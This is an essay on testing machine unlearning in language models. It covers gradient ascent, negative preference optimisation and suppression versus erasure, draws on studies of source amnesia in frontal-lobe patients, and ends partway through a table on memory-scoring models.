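# Removing a fact and removing its source: what memory loss after frontal-lobe damage suggests about testing machine unlearning

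## What it means to remove a fact and what it means to remove a source

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Developers of language models, which learn from large bodies of text to predict how a passage continues, use it when someone asks them to delete personal data, when a publisher objects to the use of its articles, or when a model has learned something dangerous. They usually test the result by checking that the model can no longer answer questions about the facts it was meant to forget. Research on human memory gives a reason to test for memory of the source too, because some people with frontal-lobe damage recall a newly learned fact as well as anyone but cannot say where they learned it.

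Suppose a regional newspaper reported that Ana Ruiz was the harbour master of a small port, and that nothing else in a model's training data mentions her. After training, the model answers correctly when a user asks what job Ruiz held. The newspaper then withdraws permission, and the developer has to remove the article.

"Remove" could mean three things. In suppression, the developer stops the model from giving the answer, but its internal numbers still hold it. In erasure, the developer takes the job title out of the model altogether, so that no rewording of the question and no inspection of the model's workings can recover it. The most demanding meaning is that the model ends up as if it had never been trained on the article, which requires removing the job title and every other effect of the article, such as a slight familiarity with the newspaper's phrasing.

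The patients keep the fact and lose its source, whereas critics of unlearning worry about a model that has lost the fact but still carries traces of its source. The patients are therefore not a direct example of such a model. At most, they show that in one kind of memory a fact can remain after its source is lost.

### Facts, events and sources in human memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. Renoult and Rugg recount in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* that he described episodic memory as a system for "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. Semantic memory was for organised knowledge of words, concepts and the relations between them, and he held that it keeps no record of how a person acquired that knowledge. Schacter and Tulving (1982)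 give an example in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*: someone may know that Caesar crossed the Rubicon in 49 BC, and the crossing has a date and a place, but the person's knowledge of it has neither. A subscriber who knows that Ruiz was harbour master has a semantic memory; if she also remembers reading about it on a train last spring, she has an episodic one too.

In a 1987 note on the chapter, Tulving called the distinction "not at all original" and credited philosophers and researchers who studied memory disorders with similar ideas. In 1972 he described the two kinds of memory as partially overlapping, and by 1983 he noted that a person can sometimes use one system to answer a question meant for the other. For example, the subscriber might reason that news about a port probably came from the port's local paper, and name the right paper without remembering reading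 it.

Source memory is knowing where, when or from whom one learned something. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* gives the example of a diner who remembers enjoying a dish and needs to remember which restaurant served it. Experimenters measure source memory separately from memory for the item. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, describe an item test, in which participants judge whether an item is old or new, and a source test, in which they judge whether it came from source A or source B. The source test normally requires more complete information than the item test.

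An old clinical case shows that a person can retain facts without any memory of their source. Schacter and Tulving retell a 1911 account by the Swiss psychiatrist Claparède of a woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Three minutes after someone read her items from a newspaper, she remembered neither the items nor being read to. Certain questions could still draw out details of the items, but she took them for ideas that had happened to cross her mind. This is a single, informal case, but an examiner who had asked only what she remembered would have concluded that she had retained nothing from the reading.

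Schacter and Tulving also remark, in parentheses, that computers could have semantic memories but not episodic ones. They reasoned that an episodic memory refers to a person's own past, so a creature without awareness of its identity over time could not have one. According to the abstract of Tulving's later *Episodic memory* (2002), the concept was first defined in terms of materials and tasks and came to include the self, subjective time and a conscious sense of one's own past. By that standard, a language model has no episodic memory to lose. But a source can still change a system that has no memory of encountering it, and such a change is enough to count as a trace in a model.

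### How a language model takes in an article

During training, a program breaks each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a text contains "Ana Ruiz, the harbour master", the model might at first give "master" a low probability after "harbour". The program measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. It then calculates how to change each of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error, and adjusts them slightly in that direction. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, across the whole collection of texts, usually combining the errors from many passages before each adjustment.

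After the article contributes a few hundred such predictions, all that remains of it in the model is a slight shift in a very large number of weights. Every other document shifts the same weights, and nothing records which document caused which shift, so no part of the model corresponds to the article. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) first warns policymakers that a developer can find and delete an entry in a database but has no comparable way to find and delete one training example in a model's weights.

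A model would not have room for a file per document in any case. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on random sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same figure holds for a recent model they mention, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, that model has room for about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. An 800-token article's equal share would be about one and a half bits, which is too little to store a single random letter.

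Models do not divide their capacity equally among passages. They reproduce some almost word for word and keep hardly anything specific from others. For this reason, Morris and colleagues separate what a model retains about a particular dataset from what it has learned about the process that generates such data. The Ruiz article could contribute to both, since it is the only place where the model could have learned her job and also another sample of how regional newspapers write about appointments. A question about Ruiz tests only what the model retains about the particular dataset.

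### What unlearning sets out to do

Much of the early interest in unlearning came from European data protection law, which gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often interpret this right as covering models trained on the data, though lawyers have not settled the point. Deleting a whole model over one person's request would be extreme, so researchers looked for a way to remove that person's contribution and leave the rest.

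The standard formulation divides the training data into the forget set, which is to be removed, and the retain set, whose effects should stay. In the Ruiz case, the forget set contains one article. Exact retraining, which trains again from the same starting point on the retain set alone, produces the model that unlearning should match. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) traces the underlying aim, a model that behaves as though it had never seen the forget set, to work by Cao and Yang in 2015.

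Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the requirement more carefully. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and it makes no sense to demand that an unlearned model equal one particular retrained model number for number. They compare distributions instead. Let *U* stand for the range of models that the unlearning procedure might produce and *R* for the range that retraining might produce, each with its probabilities. Exact unlearning requires *U* and *R* to be the same distribution. Approximate unlearning requires only that

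distance(*U*, *R*) ≤ *τ*

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance *τ*. The measure may apply to the weights or to the models' behaviour on a set of prompts, and Yoon and colleagues accept that several choices are reasonable. A great deal hangs on that choice. If the only behaviour that counts is the answer to "What was Ana Ruiz's job?", a model can come very close to the retrained one while differing from it in every other respect that the article affected.

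If asked about Ruiz, the retrained model would have no information about her and might well make up a plausible job. A model that refuses every question about her therefore departs from the standard, even though it discloses nothing. If a second newspaper had carried the same report, the retrained model could still name her job even though the article had been removed. Yoon and colleagues say that a correctly unlearned model should then name it too, since it can draw on text that the developer is entitled to use.

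A request may also concern a person instead of a text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to forget particular passages, such as "remove this article", from requests to forget everything about an entity, such as "remove Ana Ruiz". Developers usually handle the broader request by assembling a forget set of passages about the entity, which makes the two kinds of request look more alike than they are.

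Researchers disagree about how much of this should be called unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for matching a retrained model and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment, though they agree that withholding an answer is often all an application needs. Qiu and colleagues reply in effect that nobody can retrain a large model for each request, and that outside auditors often cannot obtain the training data. Their goal is a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. *SoK* (2025), another survey, defends suppression as more practical because thorough removal is hard to scale and harder to guarantee. These are good reasons for a developer to settle for less than a match with retraining, but meeting a weaker goal is not evidence that the model matches a retrained one.

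### Two common methods

Some methods preserve the guarantee of retraining with less computation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a scheme that splits the data among separately trained sub-models, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models trained on data in the forget set. The developer has to plan for this before training begins, which rules it out for nearly all existing language models. Most work on those models adjusts the finished weights instead.

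Gradient ascent is the simplest adjustment. Training lowers the model's prediction error on a text; gradient ascent runs the same procedure on the forget set with the sign reversed, so the error rises. This is meant to roughly undo the original training. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed it as a main method for language models. However, prediction error has no upper limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent keeps changing the model at full strength after it has stopped reproducing the target text, and that the model's general abilities soon collapse until it produces gibberish. Developers often add a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set, which usually helps.

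Negative preference optimisation, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed, treats each passage in the forget set as an example of a response to avoid. Let *r* be the probability that the model now gives to the passage, divided by the probability that it gave before unlearning began. The method minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/*β*) log(1 + *r*^*β*)

where *β* is a positive constant. The slope of this expression equals the slope for gradient ascent multiplied by 2*r*^*β*/(1 + *r*^*β*). At the start *r* is 1 and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. With *β* set to 1, by the time the passage has become a hundred times less probable, the multiplier has fallen to about 0.02 and the pushing has almost stopped. Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than under gradient ascent.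 On invented biographies of fictitious authors, their method gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the training data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

Both methods target the probability of the forget-set text. Neither objective includes a term for the article's other effects on the model, so if those effects disappear, it is as a by-product. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) also shows a theoretical obstacle to matching retraining in this way. When a method uses only gradients computed on the forget set, its outcome depends on the order of the model's training stages, so a method that ignores this order cannot match retraining in every case. In the accompanying experiments, models that had gone through identical stages in different orders lost different amounts of mathematical ability during unlearning, with a spread of more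 than 20 per cent.

Suppression can also look like erasure in practice. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It identified features inside each model that were specific to the class of image the model should have forgotten, then strengthened them. With most of the methods, the model largely recovered its ability to recognize that class, so it had kept the information but stopped using it. Those methods would have passed a check of the outputs alone. The proportion of methods that only suppress information may be different for language models, which are much more complex than image classifiers.

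### The question

A source trace is a measurable difference between a model trained on a source and a model retrained without it, other than a difference in their answers to questions about the source's facts. If a model fails every question about those facts, does that show that the source has left no trace?

Three different models could fail every question about Ana Ruiz. The first still stores her job title but doesn't output it. The second has lost the title but still assigns the article's wording a higher probability than a model retrained without the article would. The third was never trained on the article. All three get the same score on the questions, so distinguishing the second from the third requires measuring something other than her job and comparing the result with that of a model that never had the article.

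## Patients who recall a fact but not where they learned it

Psychologists who study amnesia have also had to measure whether a person remembers where they learned a fact, not only whether they get the answer right. In the early 1980s Schacter, Tulving and Wang taught little-known facts to a young man with severe memory damage from a head injury. One was that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later the man recalled or recognised the correct answer to more than half of the questions, but he remembered the source of only 11 per cent of the facts he had retained. He usually claimed that he had guessed, or that he had read the fact in a newspaper or magazine. A healthy person who took the same test remembered the source of every fact he got right. *Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) recounts this case and then reports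 two controlled experiments on the problem.

### Two experimenters and a set of invented facts

Healthy people also remember things without remembering where they came across them. In a 1977 experiment, students looked at photographs of faces in two rooms. Two days later they recognised 96 per cent of the faces but picked the right room only 58 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. They had to choose between the two rooms, however, so they could not answer that a face came from somewhere else. In clinical reports, by contrast, only one person had taught the patient, so the patient had no second informant to name by mistake.

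Schacter and colleagues distinguished two errors that these studies could not compare. In source forgetting, a person recalls a fact and knows that it came from the session, but names the wrong informant. In source amnesia, the person recalls the fact but does not remember learning it in the session, and attributes it to guesswork or to an outside source such as the radio.

Their first experiment made both errors possible. A man and a woman sat at opposite ends of a table with the patient between them. One of them asked a question about a person, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and gave a made-up answer, such as "fireman". Half of the people were entertainers and politicians whom the patient knew well, and half, such as "Alice Reznak", did not exist. Because the answers were made up, the patient could have learned them only in that room. The experimenters also asked lure questions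 with real and familiar answers, such as what sport Babe Ruth played. Patients could reasonably say they had learned those answers at school or from television, which gave anyone who did not remember the teaching a plausible source to name for the made-up facts too.

The experimenter repeated each question about an invented fact after asking either one or four others. If the patient then answered correctly, the experimenter asked how he or she knew. If a patient guessed the invented answer the first time, the experimenter said it was wrong and taught a different one, so that the guess would not later be mistaken for memory.

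The delays were this short because most of the eight patients could recall no more than one or two words from a list of twenty. Even so, they recalled only 30 per cent of the invented facts, or 76 answers in all. For 30 of those answers (nearly 40 per cent), the patient did not remember that either experimenter had supplied the answer. Patients usually said they had guessed or worked it out, and in about three cases in ten they named a false source. One woman correctly answered that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had learned it from a newspaper article. All eight patients answered every lure question correctly and gave sensible sources for what they knew, so they evidently understood what the experimenters were asking.

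Any weak memory might lose its source in this way, so Schacter and colleagues ran a second experiment with 24 students at the University of Toronto. The students heard 54 invented facts from two experimenters. Half of the students took the test after 20 minutes and half after a week. They recalled 55 per cent of the facts after 20 minutes and 31 per cent after a week, and the latter figure almost exactly matched the patients'. Source recall, counted over all the taught facts, including those the student could not recall, was 69 per cent after 20 minutes and 55 per cent after a week. The table shows how the participants explained the answers they recalled.

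| | Patients, within minutes | Students, after 20 minutes | Students, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts recalled | 30% | 55% | 31% |
| Of these, credited to the right experimenter | 37% | 85% | 58% |
| Credited to the wrong experimenter (source forgetting) | 24% | 12% | 36% |
| Credited to a guess or an outside source (source amnesia) | 39% | 3% | 6% |

Source forgetting was three times as common after a week as after 20 minutes, while source amnesia stayed rare. The students who had forgotten as many facts as the patients still nearly always knew that the facts they recalled had come from the session, whereas the patients often failed to connect a fact with the session at all. When patients did credit one of the experimenters, they chose the right one about as often as the students did after a week (61 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent).

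The comparison has weaknesses. The patients were 55 years old on average and the students were undergraduates. The patients were also asked each question again within minutes, in a continuous run, whereas the students heard the whole list before any test. Four healthy people of the patients' age and intelligence tried the patients' version, but they scored above 90 per cent on both facts and sources, so their memories were not weak enough for a fair comparison. Schacter and colleagues accept that healthy people might show as much source amnesia after months or years. But they argue that these people would by then recall far fewer facts than the patients did, so weak memory alone would still not explain the patients' errors.

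### The evidence for a frontal cause

Schacter and colleagues did not select their eight patients for frontal damage. Three had early Alzheimer's disease, one had no diagnosis, and the others had suffered a ruptured aneurysm, a loss of oxygen to the brain, a head injury or encephalitis. All eight showed some source amnesia, but the rate varied from 6 to 100 per cent of the facts they recalled. The researchers looked for a possible explanation for this variation.

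The researchers ranked the patients on two tests that people with frontal damage tend to do badly on. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person works out a rule for sorting cards and then has to notice when the rule changes. In a word fluency test, the person has a minute to produce words beginning with each of the letters F, A and S. Patients who did worse on these tests showed more source amnesia, with a correlation of 0.74. Their ranking did not reliably predict how many facts they recalled, and neither age nor general intelligence predicted source amnesia. The researchers advised caution because they had looked for the correlation only after seeing the results and had data from only eight people.

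In a follow-up, Schacter and colleagues gave a similar task to four patients who sorted cards as badly as the original group but did not have severe memory loss. Two had had strokes and two had had ruptured aneurysms. After half an hour they recalled only 17 per cent of the facts, yet they showed no source amnesia. The researchers concluded that people with signs of frontal damage have high rates of source amnesia only if they also have a severe memory disorder. Four patients are weak evidence for this, especially as they gave only about 16 correct answers between them. If each answer had carried a one-in-ten chance of source amnesia, there would still have been a nearly one-in-five chance of seeing none.

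Better evidence comes from patients with known frontal lesions. In *Source memory impairment in patients with frontal lobe lesions* (1989), Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire taught such patients items of general knowledge and later asked for both the facts and their sources. The patients recalled the facts about as well as healthy people did but made more mistakes about where they had learned them. Sometimes they showed source amnesia, attributing a fact from the session to an earlier, outside source. At other times they claimed to have learned a fact in the session when the session had not taught it. Reluctance to credit the session could explain the first kind of error but not the second. The patients had trouble distinguishing facts they had learned in the session from facts they had learned elsewhere.

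*Source amnesia in patients with frontal lobe damage*, a University of Ottawa thesis, comes closest to repeating the 1984 design in patients whose lesions were confined to the frontal lobes. The comparison group matched them in age and education. Both groups learned invented facts about famous and unknown people and took tests after 15 minutes and after a week. The patients recalled the facts as well as the comparison group but tended to make more source errors. Some patients with damage on the right side had trouble remembering who had presented a fact (source forgetting), and some with damage on the left had trouble remembering that they had learned it in the session (source amnesia). Unlike the 1984 follow-up, this study found errors about the session in people without a classical amnesia.

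The thesis does not support the idea that a single frontal weakness causes all these errors. In the 1984 experiment, source amnesia was associated with poor performance on card sorting and word fluency tests. In the thesis, poor card sorting was associated with source forgetting instead, while source amnesia was associated with low scores on non-verbal tests, including one of visual memory. Both studies link source errors to frontal function in some way, but they disagree about which error a standard frontal test predicts.

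Research on ageing offers broader but less direct support. Craik, Morris, Morris and Loewen reported in 1990 that healthy older people who did worse on frontal tests also showed more source amnesia. *Characterizing cognitive aging in humans with links to animal models*, a review, reports that the gap between older and younger adults is larger for source memory than for item memory. Researchers have often linked this decline to poor scores on frontal tests, and less often to problems in the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus. Because ageing affects much of the brain at once, these correlations cannot show that frontal decline causes the errors. They do give another reason to distrust the comparison between 55-year-old patients and undergraduates.

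### What frontal damage spares

*Frontal Lobes and Episodic Memory*, another review, describes a consensus that the hippocampus and its neighbouring structures, together with parts of the thalamus, form and retain new memories, and that severe damage to them causes a general amnesia. The frontal lobes guide the search for memories that the hippocampal system supplies, check what is retrieved and place it in time and space. To illustrate the difference, the review notes that most people can say at once whether they have seen *Gone with the Wind* but have to search their memory to say what they did two weekends ago.

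A question about a taught fact resembles the question about the film, since "What job did Bob Hope's father have?" contains a name that leads straight to the answer. Asking how someone knows the fact gives them much less help. People with frontal damage should then do well on the fact and badly on the source, and the lesion studies found this pattern. People with hippocampal damage have trouble with both. According to the review, they forget facts over long delays, but while they still remember a fact, their memory for its source is no worse than their memory for the fact.

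Schacter and colleagues suggested a similar division among people with amnesia. Those who do well on tests of frontal-lobe function may have lost facts and sources about equally, while those who do badly may have particular difficulty remembering the episodes in which they learned the facts. This would explain why researchers had disagreed for years about whether amnesia is fundamentally a loss of context, since they may have been studying different kinds of patients.

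The claim that frontal patients' memory for facts is intact applies to facts an experimenter has just taught them, not to everything they knew before their injury, and it depends on how the experimenter tests them. These patients usually have little trouble with lists of unrelated words or pictures, but they have difficulty recalling categorised lists and logically structured stories, apparently because they do not use the material's organisation to help them remember. MacPherson, Turner and colleagues (2016) note in *The Doors and People Test* that the deficits are clearest in free recall, where people get no cues and must devise their own way of searching. Studies of recognition, in which the person is shown the item, have given mixed results.

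Some of this trouble with recall may not be specific to memory. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* compared 39 frontal patients with 46 healthy people. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was the strongest predictor of the patients' recall but was unrelated to their recognition. A patient may therefore fail to list facts that he could supply in answer to specific questions. The finding that frontal patients recall facts as well as healthy people holds for tests that provide a good cue. If the patients had been asked to write down everything they had learned, they might well have shown a deficit for facts too.

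"Frontal damage" is also a loose description. Stuss and Alexander, in *Does Damage to the Frontal Lobes Produce Impairment in Memory?*, criticise the older practice of treating the frontal lobes as one unit, and report that damage to different frontal regions disrupts different parts of the strategic use of memory. Many psychologists divide recognition into recollection, which brings back the context in which one met an item, and familiarity, the sense of having met it before without that context. If frontal damage mainly affects memory for context, it should reduce recollection and leave familiarity intact. However, *Effect of frontal lobe lesions on the recollection and familiarity components*, which estimated the two processes from the trade-off between correct recognitions and false alarms, found that patients had lower familiarity but normal recollection. Differences in which frontal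 regions were damaged may help to explain such results.

That result does not directly contradict the source experiments, because the estimates of recollection come from judgements about whether an item is old, not about where it came from. But it is evidence against the idea that frontal damage removes the context from every memory. *The effect of focal cortical frontal and posterior lesions on recollection* (2017) also describes earlier lesion studies as conflicting, and for that reason it compared patients with damage in several separate frontal regions.

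### Whether the source is lost or out of reach

A patient who cannot say where she learned a fact may have lost the information about its source, or she may still have it but be unable to retrieve or use it. Either problem could produce the same wrong answer about the source. The difference between them resembles that between erasure and suppression in a model.

The leading theory of source memory allows for both. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay argued that people work out where a memory came from using the qualities of what they remember, because memories carry no label naming their source. Someone who remembers the look of a headline along with a fact will probably conclude that she read it, while a remembered tone of voice suggests that somebody told her. She may also reason from general knowledge, as the newspaper subscriber might about news of a port. People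 often make these judgements quickly and without noticing, but can make them slowly and deliberately when the evidence is weak. As *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes, people make more mistakes when two sources resemble each other.

On this theory, several faults could produce the same wrong answer. The original experience may have left few details behind, which is the only case where it would be right to say that the source is gone. The details may also exist but fail to come to mind. Or the person may recall them but judge them badly, for instance by mistaking a vivid memory of an experimenter's voice for something heard on television.

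Brain imaging suggests that the frontal lobes contribute more to searching for and judging memories than to storing them. In *Executive Control during Episodic Retrieval*, Dobbins, Foley and colleagues (2002) scanned healthy people making source judgements and found several distinct patterns of activity in the left frontal lobe. They linked these patterns to devising cues for a memory and monitoring what the cues bring back. In *Memory orientation and success* (2002), people tried either to recall the context in which they had met an item or to judge which of two items they had seen more recently. Frontal and parietal activity depended on which task they attempted, and largely not on whether they succeeded. The hippocampus and a neighbouring region were more active when people successfully recalled the context.

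If the frontal lobes mainly control the search of memory, damage to them should leave patients with stored details that they cannot retrieve. The imaging is consistent with this prediction but doesn't prove it. The hippocampus was less active when healthy people failed to recall a context, but this would be true whether the context was not in memory or the search had missed it.

Memories from before the injury offer a cleaner test, because frontal damage cannot have interfered with learning them. *Frontal Lobes and Episodic Memory* reports that frontal patients have trouble with the order of events even for memories formed long before their lesions. These patients therefore have a problem with retrieval, unless the damage destroyed old records of when things happened, which would contradict the consensus on where the brain keeps them. However, this evidence concerns time order, and people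 can put historical events in order by reasoning about them, without remembering how they learned of any. Some of the errors might come from difficulty with that reasoning.

### Whether help at the test restores source memory

In *Control the source*, Stampacchia, Pegg and colleagues (2019) asked whether patients would do better when the task required less control over retrieval. Their nine patients had had strokes that damaged the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that appears to help people choose between competing memories. All nine had semantic aphasia, meaning they still knew what words and objects were but had trouble using the relevant part of that knowledge. For example, they could usually connect "bank" with money but often missed its connection with a river. The hippocampus was intact in every patient. Ten healthy people of similar age took the same tests.

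In the first experiment, a tester put pictures of shopping items into a red box or a blue one. Participants later saw the items again among new ones, decided which were old, and said which box each old item had gone into. The patients found it much harder to remember the box than to recognize the item. They did better when the boxes stayed on the same sides, left and right, as during learning, and this helped them more than it helped the healthy group.

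The second experiment turned the boxes into shops. A carrot might go into the greengrocer's, where it belonged, or into the bakery. The patients remembered the shop better when it made sense, while the healthy group did about equally well either way. In the third, the participant and the tester each had a basket and "won" items for it. Both groups remembered their own winnings better than the tester's, and the drop in performance from the item question to the source question did not differ significantly between them. Stampacchia and colleagues conclude that the patients' source memory reaches normal levels when location, prior knowledge or a connection with the self makes the sources easier to tell apart.

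These results show that the size of the deficit depends on the task, but they are weaker evidence that the patients had kept the missing information. When the boxes kept their sides, a patient could answer correctly by remembering "left", without remembering the colour. In the harder version, the boxes switched sides and the testers told participants to go by colour. On some of these trials the boxes were back in their original positions, but participants were no more accurate. If a familiar location had helped them retrieve a stored colour, they might have done better on those trials, although the instruction to ignore location may have prevented this. The patients may instead have stored sides better than colours.

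Patients can also use prior knowledge to guess the source. One who remembers nothing about the carrot's shop can guess the greengrocer's and be right whenever the pairing makes sense. Some patients seem to have done this, because those with the worst semantic difficulties picked the sensible shop more often than chance when the tester had used the other one. Their high scores on the sensible pairings therefore partly reflect guessing. Psychologists can separate guessing from memory with statistical models, but these raw scores include both.

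The advantage for one's own winnings arises during learning. Winning a prize may have left a richer memory of the event, which would improve source scores whether or not the patients also had trouble with retrieval. Each basket also stayed on the same side, so location could have contributed. With groups of nine and ten people, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that there is no difference.

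It is also unclear how much of this is due to frontal damage. Seven of the nine patients had parietal damage too, and the imaging in *Memory orientation and success* linked both frontal and parietal regions to trying to recall a source. Extra context does not always help, either. In the Ottawa thesis, participants also had to remember where objects had stood on two boards. Adding colour to the task did not improve anyone's recall and led patients with left-sided damage to make more wrong attempts at placing the objects.

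### Evidence that the source never went in

Other findings suggest that some of the loss takes place during learning. Schacter and colleagues suggested in 1984 that patients with frontal signs might lack the mental resources to take in a fact and its context at the same time. Similarly, in healthy people, poor attention during learning can harm later source memory more than it harms recognition of the item, according to *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. For example, someone who concentrates on what a speaker is saying may store little about the speaker.

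Turriziani, Oliveri and colleagues (2008), in *Recognition Memory and Prefrontal Cortex*, used repeated magnetic pulses to interfere with the upper outer part of the frontal lobe in healthy volunteers just before they studied a set of items. Pulses to the right side reduced later recollection, and pulses to either side reduced familiarity. Because the pulses came before learning, the result suggests that this region helps to form memories as well as retrieve them. But the volunteers reported only whether they remembered an item or merely knew that they had seen it, and nobody asked them to name a source. The pulses also reduced familiarity, so their effect was not limited to memory for context.

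The region that Stampacchia and colleagues studied may also be involved in both storing and retrieving memories. *Frontal Lobes and Episodic Memory* describes a part of the lower frontal lobe that helps specify the cues for retrieval, and reports that its activity during learning predicts how well people later remember the material. In seven of Stampacchia's nine patients, the damage reached the middle or front of the inferior frontal gyrus, in or near this area. A patient with such damage might store fewer details about a source and also be worse at retrieving the ones she did store.

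The evidence from distraction is also mixed. The review reports that distracting healthy people during retrieval mainly hurts performance on tests that depend on the frontal lobes, and that dividing their attention similarly impairs source memory but not item memory. Healthy people can therefore fail to name a source that they might have named without the distraction. Since poor attention during learning also harms source memory, inattention could cause a failure at either learning or retrieval, and so could an injury that leaves a patient permanently inattentive.

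For frontal patients, the better supported explanation is that they have trouble retrieving and judging source information. The main evidence is their errors about memories from before the injury and brain imaging during attempted retrieval. Neither shows that a particular patient had stored the source she failed to name, and some of the loss probably occurs during learning.

To tell whether a patient has lost the source or just cannot retrieve it, researchers need a test that does not rely on the patient's own search. Researchers on a project listed by Grantome, a database of research grants, planned to give frontal patients both direct tests, which ask them to recollect the source, and indirect tests, which do not require deliberate recollection. For instance, an experimenter might check whether a patient identifies a muffled word more easily in the voice that first spoke it. A patient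 who could not name the speaker but still benefited from the familiar voice would have kept some information about the source. If she failed both tests, the source might be gone, or the indirect test might have been too crude to detect what was left.

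## Whether the patients' case carries over to language models

Someone who wanted to argue from the patients to language models could do it in four steps:

1. Some patients recall facts without recalling their sources.
2. Human memory therefore holds facts and sources separately.
3. Language models also hold facts and sources separately.
4. Removing a fact from a language model can therefore leave traces of its source.

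The lesion studies support the opening premise, at least for facts that an experimenter has just taught and then asks about with a good cue. The rest of the argument is much weaker. The patients' results do not show that the brain stores facts and sources separately, and they are not evidence of how a language model stores information. The conclusion also requires memory of a source to outlast memory of the fact, whereas the patients remembered facts but forgot where they had learned them.

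### Whether the patients show two separate kinds of memory

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. In a single dissociation, patients do badly on task A and normally on task B. A double dissociation adds other patients, with different damage, who do badly on B and normally on A. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (2023) gives the standard example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension.

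Patients with frontal-lobe damage who know a fact but not its source show a single dissociation. A double dissociation would also require patients who remember where they learned something but not what they learned. Patients with hippocampal damage don't show this pattern, because they have trouble remembering both.

A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* says it is widely accepted that source tasks are harder than item tasks. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* (2021) adds that one task may be less sensitive, or one process harder to measure. Suppose each memory has a single strength between 0 and 10, and a person needs a strength of 3 to answer a question about the fact and 6 to name its source. An injury that lowers the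 strength of every memory by 3 will turn an 8 into a 5. The patient still knows the fact but can no longer name its source, although there is only one store and the injury affected all of it equally.

Two findings count against this explanation. The same injury would turn a 5 into a 2, so patients should lose some facts too, but the frontal patients whom Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire tested recalled facts about as well as healthy people. After a week, the students in the 1984 experiment recalled as few facts as the amnesic patients did, but they rarely forgot that they had learned them in the session. Neither finding is decisive, since a small study can miss a modest loss of facts and the students took a different test from the patients. Still, difficulty alone poorly explains why patients attributed their knowledge to a guess or a newspaper. It better explains why they confused the two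 experimenters, since the students did so about as often when they named either one as the source.

Even a double dissociation would not prove that there are two stores. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), argues that inferring separate modules from a double dissociation is an inference to the best explanation, not the only possible one. Simulations of brain damage have supplied some of the alternatives. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a small neural network that Plaut built in 1995 to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. Its feed-forward connections carried activity in one direction, and its recurrent connections carried it in loops. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words and made more use of the recurrent connections. When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the network did worse on abstract words, and when he damaged the recurrent ones, it did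 worse on concrete words. The network had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words, although the usual reasoning from a double dissociation would lead one to infer them.

Apparent double dissociations can arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports them in a network with a single mechanism and explains them as the two ends of a bell curve of performance. Researchers who publish only their most striking cases could be reporting the ends of such a curve. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* (2018) fitted a memory model with no separate verbal and spatial parts to a double dissociation. But other researchers who have simulated damage doubt that a sound double dissociation can arise in a network that spreads all its work over all its units.

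*Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) suggests that a dissociation can also come from a change in how a system monitors itself and sets priorities. This would fit the frontal patients well. If they have trouble searching for sources and judging them, the fact and its source could be stored together in memory, and the injury would affect only what the patient can do with them. The patients therefore support only the premise that a person can recall a fact while failing to identify its source, which is weaker than the argument needs.

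### How the scoring changes the result

Whether a group is found to have lost only its memory of sources also depends on how researchers score the test. In a typical experiment, people study items from two sources, such as the top and bottom of a screen, and later judge whether each test item is new, from source 1 or from source 2. Some correct answers are guesses, so researchers often estimate what people remember with a multinomial processing tree, a diagram that splits each trial into steps and gives each step a probability. Cooper, Greve and Henson (2017) compared two such trees in *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*.

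In the Item-Source model, a person remembers an item with probability *Di*, and a person who remembers the item also remembers its source with probability *Ds*. In the Source-Item model, a person retrieves the whole episode, item and source together, with probability *Ds*. If that fails, the item may still seem familiar, with probability *Di*. The two models use the same symbols for different things:

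| What the person remembers | Item-Source model | Source-Item model |
|---|---|---|
| Item and source | *Di* × *Ds* | *Ds* |
| Item only | *Di* × (1 − *Ds*) | (1 − *Ds*) × *Di* |
| Neither | 1 − *Di* | (1 − *Ds*) × (1 − *Di*) |
| Source only | no such state | no such state |

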